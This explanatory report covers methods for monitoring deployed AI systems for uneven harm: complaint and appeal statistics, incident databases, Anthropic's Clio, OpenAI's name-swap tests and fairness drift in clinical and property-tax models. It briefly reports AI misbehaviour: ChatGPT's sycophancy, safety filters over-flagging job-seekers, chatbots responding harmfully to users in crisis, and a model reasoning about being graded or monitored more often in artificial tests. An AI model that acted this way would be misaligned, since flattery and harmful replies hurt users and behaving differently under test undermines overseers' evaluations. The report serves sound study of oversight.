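The calculation requires each group's share of the population, and a modest error in that share can eliminate a finding. Suppose a group files 17.5 percent of reports and the organisation believes the group makes up 10 percent of applicants. With a b of 1.25, the group's relative risk is at least 1.4. If the group actually makes up 14 percent of applicants, that minimum falls to 1.0. Organisations that infer race from names and addresses could easily make errors of this size. Even in the vaccine trial, the government data gave coverage by age and by sex but not by both together, so the researchers multiplied the two. Shares also change as new people start using a system, so the test needs updated figures.

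A limit on differences in reporting is harder to justify. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) estimates how likely New York residents were to report storm-related incidents to the city. The estimated chance ranged from about 0.1 to 0.9 across census tracts, and it was higher where more residents were white, even after controlling for five other demographic features. Small neighbourhoods differ more than broad groups do, so this ninefold range overstates the likely difference between, say, men and women. Even so, a limit of 1.25 looks optimistic unless an organisation has evidence for it.

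*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) presents a statistical technique for identifying under-reporting without an outside estimate of how many incidents occurred. More simply, an organisation that audits a random sample of its decisions can take those that turned out to be wrong and count how many people in each group had complained.

The basic version of the test also assumes that reports are independent and come from the same distribution over time. A news story or an organised campaign can violate that assumption. With the bets described above, 17 consecutive reports from one group would raise its score from 1 to 305 and trigger an alarm, even if all 17 people had read the same article. Dai and colleagues note that other probability models can replace this one. With any model, an organisation should check for duplicates and sudden bursts before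 treating an alarm as evidence of harm. A burst may also reflect a real problem, as it did with ChatGPT's sycophancy.

### Appeals and overturned decisions

An appeal is a complaint that someone has to rule on, so appeal records show rulings as well as the number of complaints. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the overturn rate is the share of those appeals that succeed.

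| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
| Successful appeals | 100 (50% of appeals) | 35 (70% of appeals) |
| Successful appeals as a share of all rejections | 10% | 3.5% |

Group A has almost three times as many successful appeals as group B, which suggests that the office makes more mistakes about group A. But group B has the higher overturn rate, which suggests that the office treats group B worse. Neither figure is the error rate, because nobody has reviewed the 950 rejections in group B that weren't appealed. If the reviewers are always right, group B has between 35 and 985 wrongful rejections.

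A low appeal rate combined with a high overturn rate suggests that people with good cases are not appealing, although it could also mean that only those with the most obvious cases appeal. To find out which, the office can review a random sample of unappealed rejections from each group. A low overturn rate is also ambiguous, because reviewers may be deferring to the system.

Cook County, Illinois, uses a machine-learning model to estimate what homes are worth for property tax, and owners can appeal. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) analysed 3.7 million annual assessments from 2021 to 2024. Owners appealed 13.4 percent of them to the assessor, and about half of those who appealed got a lower value. Among homes with similar assessed values, owners in an entirely Black and Hispanic neighbourhood would be 5.4 percentage points less likely to appeal than owners in a neighbourhood with no Black or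 Hispanic residents. If they did appeal, they would be 7.7 points more likely to win, despite being less likely to have hired an agent.

That is the warning pattern, but it doesn't prove that the county over-assessed more homes in those neighbourhoods, because Liu could not observe over-assessment among owners who didn't appeal. Liu treats the figures as descriptive.

Differences by home value were larger. The owner of a home assessed at about 2.7 times the value of another was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal and 23 points more likely to win. The county has long over-assessed cheaper homes relative to expensive ones, so a map of successful appeals would have drawn attention away from many of the people paying too much.

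People may not appeal because they have no useful way to do so. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) uses the term "contestation failure" for any structural barrier to a meaningful challenge, including an appeal body that formally exists but sets unrealistic standards or offers no remedy. Some people never learn why the system rejected them. Others can appeal, but only to reviewers with unlimited discretion and without clear criteria for success. An organisation can look for such barriers by recording, for each group, how many people received a usable explanation, how many abandoned an appeal, and how long the rest waited. If appeals rise after the organisation simplifies the form, the earlier low rate did not mean that people were satisfied.

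### Incident databases and the news

The best-known public records of AI harm are built mainly from news stories. Volunteers submit material to the AI Incident Database, and editors review it. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84 percent of the submissions. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to classify news articles, held 9,218 incidents. The monitor can count articles published more than four days apart as separate events, so one incident may appear several times.

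A harm enters such a database only if someone notices it, attributes it to AI, records it and reports it, and the report is then picked up and judged to be within scope. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a chatbot's shocking answer to an American user, which easily meets these conditions, with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. In the second case, no applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. Uneven harm often resembles this case. One participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that the incidents people monitor are "so dependent on news coverage".

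Trends in these databases are also hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but a few of the 2025 entries summarised whole classes of harm, so the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. The researchers also made a separate estimate from usage figures and OpenAI's published data. They estimated that US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million had poor responses, and in 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million did. By this estimate, total harm rose while the share of these conversations with poor responses fell from about 60 to 33 percent. The estimate applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot and does not distinguish teenagers from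 other users, so it could hide a worsening problem among the young.

Formal incident rules can also miss patterns when they assess each incident separately. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that existing AI frameworks do this, so many minor harms may never count together as a serious incident. EU financial-sector rules, by contrast, require firms to combine related technology incidents with the same root cause.

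News databases are useful for learning what kinds of harm are possible. They cannot be used for the test described above, because a collection covering every AI system has no single population from which to calculate a group's expected share of reports.

### A reporting channel for one system

In June 2025, Dai, Raji and colleagues first proposed a different arrangement called aggregated individual reporting. Members of the affected population report specific experiences with one named system, an administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and certain results lead to action. People who don't use the system, such as a chatbot user's family or a hospital's patients, can also be allowed to report.

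Two US government systems show why combining reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes consumers' complaints to the companies concerned, which must respond. This can help the person who complained. Academics have also found troubling patterns in the complaints database, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from patterns in it. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way.

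The choice of administrator affects both what the channel can find out and what happens next.

| Administrator | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's operator | OpenAI for ChatGPT | Knows when the system changed and can withdraw an update | Can ignore or conceal the findings |
| An organisation that uses the system | A hospital with an AI tool that writes up consultations | Can change its own rules and press the supplier | Does not control the product |
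| An outside body | A regulator or charity | Can apply public or legal pressure | Has little internal data and often no lasting funding |

The administrator also has to decide what to ask on the form. Testing for uneven harm requires knowing which group each reporter belongs to, while a description in the person's own words is more likely to reveal an unexpected problem. A link sent with every decision will reach different people from an advertisement on social media. Paying for reports that prove correct may bring in more of them, but may also attract people who try to exploit the payments. Like any other monitoring, the channel also needs a rule for when to start a review.

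For AI systems, this is still largely a proposal. According to the proposal, there is no known public channel of this kind in mainstream use, so it is not yet known whether enough people would report, or whether the groups that complain least elsewhere would use it. A finding also doesn't oblige a developer to act. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's study but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result.

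## Monitoring chatbots and other general-purpose assistants

A benefits-screening system makes one kind of decision, so an analyst can count how often it is wrong. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude may draft a cover letter, explain a rash and write a bedtime story for the same person. Two very different cover letters can both be good, so an analyst can't compute a false positive rate for them.

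Faults are hard even to define when a model has no fixed purpose. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* points out that judging fairness requires a context, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. For example, if developers train a model never to produce racist language, it may no longer help people find racially restrictive covenants, clauses in old US property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home.

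Operators also know little about their users. They may have an email address and a language, but rarely a record of age, race or education. And harm can build up over a long conversation in which every reply looks acceptable. Companies have responded by sorting conversations into types, replaying real requests with one detail about the user changed, and testing separately for the people most at risk.

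### Sorting conversations without reading them

Anthropic's tool for studying what people do with Claude is called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a random sample and records a few attributes, such as the language, the number of turns and a summary of the user's request. The summary is at most two sentences long and must not contain names or other identifying details.
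2. Software converts each summary into 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups the conversations that are closest together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude reads some of the summaries in each remaining group, along with similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a short description.
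5. Claude checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description contains private information.
6. Claude arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. Analysts can explore these on a map and colour it by language or by the share of requests Claude refused.

The broad definition of private information covers anything that could identify a 15-person business or a village of 100 people. In a test on 5,000 conversations, such information appeared in about 10 percent of the raw conversations, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) challenges this protection, and gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group small enough to discard.

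Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, which is cheap enough for routine use. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, it chose the right one of 20 categories 94 percent of the time. Accuracy ranged from 95.4 percent in English to 92.7 percent in Georgian, so comparisons between languages would be slightly less reliable for some languages than for others. Slang and spelling mistakes in real conversations may widen that difference.

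The researchers also examined Anthropic's own safety filters, which detect and can block harmful conversations. For each group of conversations, they compared how often the filters raised a flag with how worrying Claude rated the content. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the filters often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV or job application, perhaps because the personal details in these documents looked like an attempt to track someone. An overall flag rate would not have shown that job-seekers were wrongly flagged disproportionately often. However, the comparison treats Claude's rating as correct, so it cannot reveal a bias that Claude and the filters share.

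Clio's privacy rules make it less useful for finding harm to small groups. Suppose a sample of one million conversations includes 200 in a minority language, and Claude gives dangerous medical advice in 20 of them. If a group must contain at least 50 conversations, Clio would either drop those 20 or merge them into a larger group about health, where few people would notice them. A bigger sample would help, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool isn't useful for identifying rare behaviour.

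When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, so a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic could in principle use the same arrangement to look for uneven harm, but this would significantly reduce users' privacy. Even then, Clio does not support analysis by geography, and it covers only what people type, so it cannot show whether someone followed the medical advice they received.

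### Replaying requests under a different name

Grouping conversations shows what different people ask for, but not whether the assistant would treat them differently if they asked for the same thing. OpenAI tested this in 2024 by changing only the user's name. The models it studied are now old, but the design is still the clearest example of the method.

ChatGPT can learn a user's name through Memory, which keeps facts from earlier chats, or through Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. When Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) wrote *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15 percent of chats. They took 1.1 million English requests that paying users had made up to January 2024 and sorted the requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. They then generated new replies under names typical of women and men and of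 four racial groups. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different reply would have changed what the user wrote next.

Another model, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of replies. When the researchers labeled each reply with the group that had received it, GPT-4o classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, even after they swapped the labels. They therefore hid the labels and asked it which would be a harmful stereotype: giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man, the reverse, or neither.

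Chatbots give varying answers to the same request, so some stereotypes appear by luck. Suppose someone asks for project ideas in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time for everyone. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering. In another quarter, it will be the other way round. The study subtracts one rate from the other:

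net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit its reverse

Here the net rate is zero, which is right, because the name has made no difference.

Across random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 percent for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks and highest for story requests, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2 percent. The other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. The researchers found no significant difference between groups in the quality of replies, including accuracy and clarity.

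The results for race are less certain because GPT-4o's ratings agreed less closely with those of human raters. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, but 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. A monitoring team that uses a model as a judge needs to check its ratings against human ratings separately for each group. Otherwise, the team may conclude that a gap is small when the model is just poor at detecting it.

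Changing only the user's name also misses harms tied to how people write or what they write about. Eloundou and colleagues note that groups differ in both, and their method holds both constant. If ChatGPT gave worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect, changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" at the top of a standard English request would not reveal it.

OpenAI still uses a narrower form of the test. Its system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety tests, describes short conversations in which a user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request. The test uses more than 600 requests that OpenAI chose because they produced high rates of bias in the older GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten to estimate bias in normal use.

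A fixed set of requests makes it easy to compare one model with the next, but dividing by ten to estimate bias in normal use is questionable. A new model could improve on these 600 requests but develop a bias elsewhere, and the estimate would still fall. The original study, with its million real requests, was better suited to finding unexpected biases.

Replaying real traffic also seems to make a model less likely to recognise a test. When OpenAI replayed past conversations and coding sessions, GPT-5.6 very rarely wrote in its reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it, but it did so much more often in some artificial tests. OpenAI also estimated rates of prohibited content for GPT-5.5 on a sample resembling its users' traffic, with identities removed. An operator that already produces such an estimate could compute it separately for each language with little extra work.

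### Language, dialect and education

An assistant may serve people badly because of how they write or speak, even if it knows nothing else about them. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, which found that GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when a short description placed before the question said the user had weaker English or less education. Accuracy is easy to compare on such questions because they have right answers. But few people tell a chatbot their level of education, so the size of the effect could be quite different in ordinary conversation.

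Dialect matters most obviously for voice assistants. *Disclosure and Evaluation* cites research showing that speech recognition consistently performs worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. It warns that errors in a court transcript could later affect a legal decision.

Language is the easiest of these traits to use for live monitoring, because it is visible in the conversation itself. Comparisons between languages still have to account for what people ask. Suppose an assistant refuses 1 percent of coding requests and 6 percent of medical ones in every language. If medical requests make up 10 percent of conversations in English and 40 percent in Portuguese, and the rest are coding requests, the overall refusal rates are 1.5 and 3 percent. Portuguese speakers are refused twice as often, even though the assistant treats the same request alike in both languages. Both the rates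 for each task and the overall rates are worth reporting, since the former help developers find faults and the latter measure what users experience.

Tamkin and colleagues found that people discuss different subjects in different languages. In their sample of about 2.3 million conversations, Japanese and Chinese speakers were more likely than others to discuss care for the elderly.

To measure the quality of answers, which refusal rates don't capture, an operator can draw an equal number of conversations from each language, match them by task, and ask fluent speakers to rate them without knowing which model or version produced them. Raters of conversations in a dialect need to speak it, since others may mistake the assistant's misunderstanding for a reasonable answer to a badly worded question.

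### Harm to a small share of users

Some of the people most at risk from a chatbot do not share a demographic group that an operator would think to compare. A person in a manic episode can be any age or background and may have been well a month earlier. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At a billion weekly users, those shares would be 700,000 and 1.5 million people.

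These figures describe people's apparent condition, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. To measure harm, an operator also needs to know how often the assistant responded badly. In the example below, the response rates are invented and an update doubles the share of bad responses.

| | Before the update | After the update |
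|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Users with signs of suicidal planning | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Those who get a harmful response | 75,000 (5%) | 150,000 (10%) |
| Harmful responses as a share of all users | 0.0075% | 0.015% |

On a dashboard that covers all users, the change is less than 0.01 percentage points, but it means that another 75,000 people at risk receive a harmful response each week. The right denominator is therefore the number of people at risk, although they are difficult to identify.

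Suppose a detector identifies 90 percent of these 1.5 million people and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 1.35 million people who are at risk and about one million who are not, so more than four in ten of its flags would be wrong. A small change in the detector could change the estimate more than a real change in users' wellbeing would. If the detector catches only 60 percent of cases in another language, speakers of that language will seem to be at lower risk only because the detector misses more of their cases. Clinicians who speak the language would have to review a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations to tell whether the difference in risk is real.

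Checking messages one at a time also misses some cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests built from difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. Typically, no single message in these conversations reveals the danger, but the conversation as a whole can. OpenAI also tests the model with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. A monitor that follows someone over weeks has to link those conversations to one account. Clio's ordinary settings prevent this, so an operator cannot get the full benefit of both.

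Teenagers are a vulnerable group that an operator can try to identify. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and tests its models on these rules in six areas, including eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI cautions that the tests focus on hard and unusual cases, so the scores do not estimate how often problems occur in normal use. The tests also cannot show what happens when the system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult. A useful live metric would be the share of known teenagers whom the age prediction misses, broken down by language and by how they use the product.

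### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can test a chatbot by sending it requests, but they can't see what it tells everyone else. *Disclosure and Evaluation* sorts evaluations into eight kinds by when they happen, whether the data are natural or artificial, and who carries them out. Only one kind, incident reporting, gives outsiders natural data from after launch, and it has the gaps described earlier.

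Outsiders can repeat only part of the name-swap study. Eloundou and colleagues published the text that ChatGPT used to introduce a user's Custom Instructions, so anyone with programming access could run a similar test, but they could not make the Memory feature available in the same way. In their results for GPT-4o mini, harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common across tasks when the name came from Memory than when it came from Custom Instructions. An outside test that used only Custom Instructions would therefore have understated the problem for some users.

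Outsiders also lack access to users' real requests. Two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each contain about a million conversations, but they don't reflect typical use of commercial assistants. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat has many requests to write prompts for an image generator, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has many attempts to test a model's limits. Researchers can use these collections to discover that a fault exists, but not to estimate how many people encounter it.

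Experiments with volunteers, such as the sycophancy study described earlier, can measure effects on people that logs don't record. They are less suited to rare harms. If one user in a thousand is at risk, an experiment with 1,600 people will include only one or two of them. It would also be unethical to deliberately expose someone in crisis to a worse chatbot.

As a result, only the companies can check their most important figures. Outsiders cannot rerun Anthropic's Clio on the same conversations or check OpenAI's estimate of how many users are in crisis. A company could let an independent auditor draw the sample, mix in unmarked conversations with known answers, and compare the company's results with those answers, without releasing any user's messages to the public.

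### When one company builds on another's model

Many people use a general-purpose model without dealing with the company that made it. A bank, for example, might build a customer-service assistant on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The bank is the deployer, the model company is the provider, and each has information the other needs.

| | Model provider | Deployer | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
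| How the model was trained and changed | Knows | Knows what the provider discloses | Knows what the provider discloses |
| Conversations | Sees those that contracts and privacy rules allow | Sees those in its own product | Sees public or donated ones |
| Who the users are | Seldom knows | May know from account records | Knows only about volunteers |
| What happened afterwards | Seldom knows | Often knows, for example whether a customer got a refund | Can ask the people affected |
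| The same fault in other products | Can look for it | Cannot see it | Can test products open to the public |

Contracts further limit what the provider can monitor. Tamkin and colleagues' published results exclude Anthropic's business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through another company's software. Anthropic does run Clio on some of its API traffic for safety investigations, but it excludes certain customers, such as trusted organisations whose agreements forbid it to retain their data.

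Suppose 300 companies use the same model, and each has 40 customers who write in a particular dialect. The assistant fails 15 percent of these customers and 10 percent of everyone else. Any one company would see six failures where four would be normal, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all 300 companies, there would be 1,800 failures instead of 1,200, which is too large a difference to be chance. Each company could send the provider a monthly count of failures by group, without sending any conversations, and the provider could add them up. The companies and the provider would first have to agree on what counts as a failure, and the companies would need to know which customers write in the dialect.

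*Disclosure and Evaluation* proposes that providers disclose which organisations use their models and in what fields. It asks deployers to collect information about users' social groups, and to disclose how their products personalise answers and what people use them for. Without this information, it argues, providers and deployers can blame each other when a product discriminates. Because recording group membership can endanger some people, such as non-citizens, it suggests keeping the data separate and reserving it for auditors and public agencies. The proposal does not show that companies will share this information. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops still described a lack of shared information about data, model components and incidents.

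A deployer can investigate uneven performance without the provider's help. If the bank's assistant gives worse answers to customers with limited English, the fault may lie in the model, the bank's own instructions or the documents the assistant consults. The bank can send the same requests to the model alone, then add its instructions, then add the documents. If the model alone shows the gap, the bank should take the problem to the provider or try another model. If the gap appears only once the instructions are added, the bank can fix it that day. Repeating the test weekly would also help the bank notice if the provider has changed the model without telling it.

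## How gaps between groups change after launch

Fairness drift is a change in the gap between groups after launch, whether or not the model changes. The term was in use in clinical AI by 2022, when *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* raised the questions of how to test for it and when it should lead a hospital to pause a tool. Two studies have since followed such gaps for years, one in surgical predictions at US veterans' hospitals and the other in property values in Cook County, Illinois.

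### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built three models that predict death, unplanned hospital readmission, and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They followed the design of a risk calculator that US surgeons have used for more than ten years. They trained the models on operations from 2013 and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The data cover 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients. The researchers ran the models on past records, so no doctor could act on a prediction and prevent the event.

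They compared women with men and Black patients with white patients. Accuracy here is the share of patients a model correctly classified as high or low risk, and sensitivity is the share of complications it flagged. Most patients have no complications, so accuracy depends mainly on how well a model avoids false alarms.

The gaps at the start, in percentage points, were as follows. Brackets mark differences that could easily be chance.

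| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, women minus men | +12.5 | +9.6 | +9.0 |
| Sensitivity, women minus men | (+8.6) | −13.8 | −17.9 |
| Accuracy, Black minus white | +2.0 | (−0.5) | +1.3 |

The models raised fewer false alarms about women but missed more of their readmissions and pneumonias. Some such difference was likely, because complications were rarer in women and the researchers used the same cut-off for everyone.

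All three models became less accurate and less well calibrated over the decade, but the gaps did not all follow:

- The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models.
- The calibration gap between women and men narrowed in the death and pneumonia models.
- The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both races, but faster for Black patients. It had started slightly more accurate for them, so the gap probably closed and then opened in the other direction.
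- The readmission model deteriorated most overall, yet its gaps between Black and white patients stayed about the same.

A fall in overall performance is therefore a poor guide to whether a gap has changed.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many metrics without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold than usual (0.01). They tested for straight-line trends, which can miss a gap that opens and closes again. Small numbers are a problem even in a dataset this large. An average quarter included about 3,700 operations on women, of which fewer than 90 led to pneumonia and fewer than 40 to death. The researchers could not analyse racial groups other than Black and white.

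### Groups whose data shift at different speeds

In the pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men shrank while the accuracy gap grew. Men had started slightly ahead on calibration but behind on accuracy, so when the model's predictions for men got worse, they moved closer to women on calibration and fell further behind on accuracy. The invented figures below follow the same pattern, with calibration error defined as the average distance between predicted and actual risk.

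| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error at launch | 1.0 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Calibration error later | 1.0 points | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Accuracy at launch | 89% | 80% | 9 points |
| Accuracy later | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

A team that tracked only the calibration gap would report an improvement, although the model had not improved for anyone.

The study does not establish why the predictions worsened faster for some groups. One possibility is that an outcome becomes more common in one group than in another. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out what follows if that is the only change, so that people with the outcome look the same to the model as before, and so do people without it. The false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) then stay the same in each group, but the selection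 rate depends on the base rate p:

selection rate = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose 30 percent of the people in each of two groups are genuine cases, and a model misses 20 percent of genuine cases and wrongly flags 20 percent of everyone else. It flags 38 percent of each group, and 63 percent of those flags are right. If the share of genuine cases rises to 50 percent in group B only, the model flags half of group B, and 80 percent of those flags are right. The groups now differ by 12 percentage points in selection rate and 17 in precision, but their error rates are still equal. An organisation would detect this drift by monitoring selection rates but not by monitoring error rates.

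In the veterans' data, false positive rates changed for both sexes in all three models, so a change in how common complications were cannot be the whole explanation. The patients also changed. Kidney failure was recorded for 11.5 percent of operations in 2013 and 14.6 percent of those in the following decade, and complicated high blood pressure rose from 5.9 to 10.5 percent. The readmission rate, however, fell from 9.3 percent in 2013 to 7.3 percent in 2023. A model that treated these diagnoses as warning signs would flag more patients who then recovered normally. That would fit the readmission model's results, since it caught a larger share of readmissions over time while its accuracy fell. If these diagnoses increased faster among men, false alarms about men would too, but the study did not test this.

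### Updates that mainly serve the majority

Davis and colleagues also kept a second copy of each model, which software recalibrated on recent cases whenever a drift-detection algorithm found that calibration had worsened across all patients. Recalibration corrects a model's scores without retraining it. For example, if only 7 percent of patients with a score of 10 percent have recently had the complication, recalibration changes that score to 7 percent. Over the decade, the software recalibrated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

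Recalibration gives everyone with the same score the same correction, so the largest group has the most influence on it. Suppose patients with a score of 10 percent have a true risk of 7 percent if they are men and 10 percent if they are women. If 91 percent of these patients are men, as in the study as a whole, recalibration changes the score to about 7.3 percent. The new score is nearly right for men but understates the risk for women, whose original scores were correct.

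The actual effects were mixed:

| Gap | Original model | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Death: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | No detectable difference from the original |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and white | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved for both |
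| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed about the same, so ended wider than in the original |
| Readmission: accuracy, Black and white | Stable | Stable |

According to the paper's discussion, recalibration reduced the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between women and men, but the paper's statistical test showed no such effect.

Recalibrating the pneumonia model improved calibration more for men than for women, probably because the data included about ten times as many operations on men. The gap widened because men gained more, not because the update harmed women, and an organisation might accept this if women's scores were good enough. The readmission model recovered, but it ended up catching a smaller share of readmissions than at launch, which was worse for patients in general.

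Other updates do leave a minority worse off. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated an update to a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The update added laboratory results, which 83 percent of patients had three hours after arrival. The researchers compared the updated model with one retrained on the old kinds of data. Each model listed the 20 percent of patients it rated most likely to be admitted.

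| Share of admitted patients on the list | Retrained on old kinds of data | Updated with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| All admitted patients | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Those without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% |

The main reason was that the updated model had learned that patients without tests tend to be less ill. This is true on average, and the model's calibration for untested patients improved. But the update also moved seriously ill untested patients down the list, below patients with worrying test results. Data from a second hospital gave almost the same result, a fall from 22.6 to 4.9 percent.

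These were simulations, so no patient went untreated. They show how an update can create a disadvantaged group that nobody had thought to monitor, in this case people without a test result. At both hospitals, Black patients were the least likely to have results by that point. Siddappa and colleagues avoided the loss by reserving the same share of the list for untested patients as before the update. The list then included 18.7 percent of the untested patients who were admitted, and the overall figure fell only to 38.1 percent.

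### Outputs that stay fixed while the world moves

Cook County reassesses each home every three years and bases property tax on that value until the next reassessment, even as house prices change. Liu, whose analysis of the county's appeals appeared earlier, also studied how this lag affects the over-assessment of cheaper homes.

The measure is the price slope. For each home sold, Liu divides the county's value by the sale price and estimates how that ratio varies with price:

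log(assessed value / sale price) = constant + slope × log(sale price)

A slope of zero means the county assesses cheap and expensive homes at the same fraction of their price. Chicago's slope in 2020 was about −0.43, after allowing for neighbourhoods' racial make-up. If one home sold for twice as much as another in the same township, the county had typically assessed the more expensive one at a 26 percent smaller fraction of its price, so the owner of the cheaper home paid a higher effective tax rate.

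Part of any negative slope is an artefact, because a home that happens to sell for an unusually high price looks both expensive and under-assessed, even if the county valued it correctly. Changes in the slope are therefore more informative than its level.

Chicago's old values came from simple formulas for each township and undocumented manual adjustments. The county replaced this system with a machine-learning model and more detailed data, first in Chicago in 2021, then in the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu used 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022 to estimate the effect in Chicago, comparing the change in the city's slope with the change over the same months in suburbs still on the old system.

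Chicago's slope rose by 0.216 on average over the two years after the reform, which removed about half the disparity. The county's value for a $200,000 home fell by about 19 percent relative to its value for a $543,000 home. If the whole adjustment went to the cheaper home, its owner would save about $660 a year. The average error in Chicago's assessed values fell from 40 to 28 percent. In the northern suburbs, where values were already more accurate and the slope was half as steep, the new model made no clear difference.

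The Chicago result is less certain than the number of sales suggests, because the county introduced the model region by region and there are only three regions. Liu's preferred method accounts for this and gives a p-value of 0.03, or 0.08 without adjusting for racial make-up. Another check reassigned the reform to each region in turn. Chicago's effect was the largest, but with three regions this check cannot give a p-value below one in three.

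It is also unclear which part of the reform helped. In 2021 the county applied an extra adjustment designed to prevent over-assessment of cheaper homes. Chicago's 2024 values, produced without it, kept about 70 percent of the improvement since 2018, so the adjustment was probably not the main cause. In *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms* (2025), the Cook County Assessor's Office announced a University of Chicago evaluation of the years 2019 to 2024, which also found that assessments had become much fairer. Liu points out that the evaluation does not estimate what would have happened without the reforms.

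A disparity can shrink without any reform. In the southern suburbs the slope moved from −0.46 in 2017 to −0.38 in 2020, although the 2017 values were still in force. Prices in cheap neighbourhoods had risen faster than prices in expensive ones. Suppose the county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000, which gives ratios of 1.2 and 0.9. If the homes would sell for $150,000 and $480,000 three years later, and the county hasn't changed its values, the ratios are now 0.8 and 0.75, and most of the disparity has gone. If the expensive home had gained value faster, the disparity would have grown.

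The move from −0.46 to −0.38 is weak evidence by itself, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.06. A comparison between neighbourhoods, which ignores differences among homes within each one, gives a clearer result. Its slope rose from −0.23 to −0.05 over the same three years and had reached about +0.05 by the time the new model arrived. The mix of homes sold also changed, so rising prices may not explain all of the movement. Liu argues that the timing of audits should depend on such market movements instead of the calendar.

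### Why the 2023 reassessment brought no gain

When the new model reached the southern suburbs, the estimated effect on the price slope was 0.007, with a standard error of 0.033. The comparison regions already had the model, which makes this estimate harder to interpret. In a simpler check using the same homes sold in 2023, the slope also changed little, from −0.39 with the old values to −0.43 with the new ones.

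Liu explains that a reassessment discards the old values and predicts every home's value from scratch, so the new slope does not depend on the old one. In all seven reassessments since 2019, the slope between neighbourhoods ended up within about 0.1 of zero. The apparent effect of a reassessment therefore depends heavily on the slope the market had already produced.

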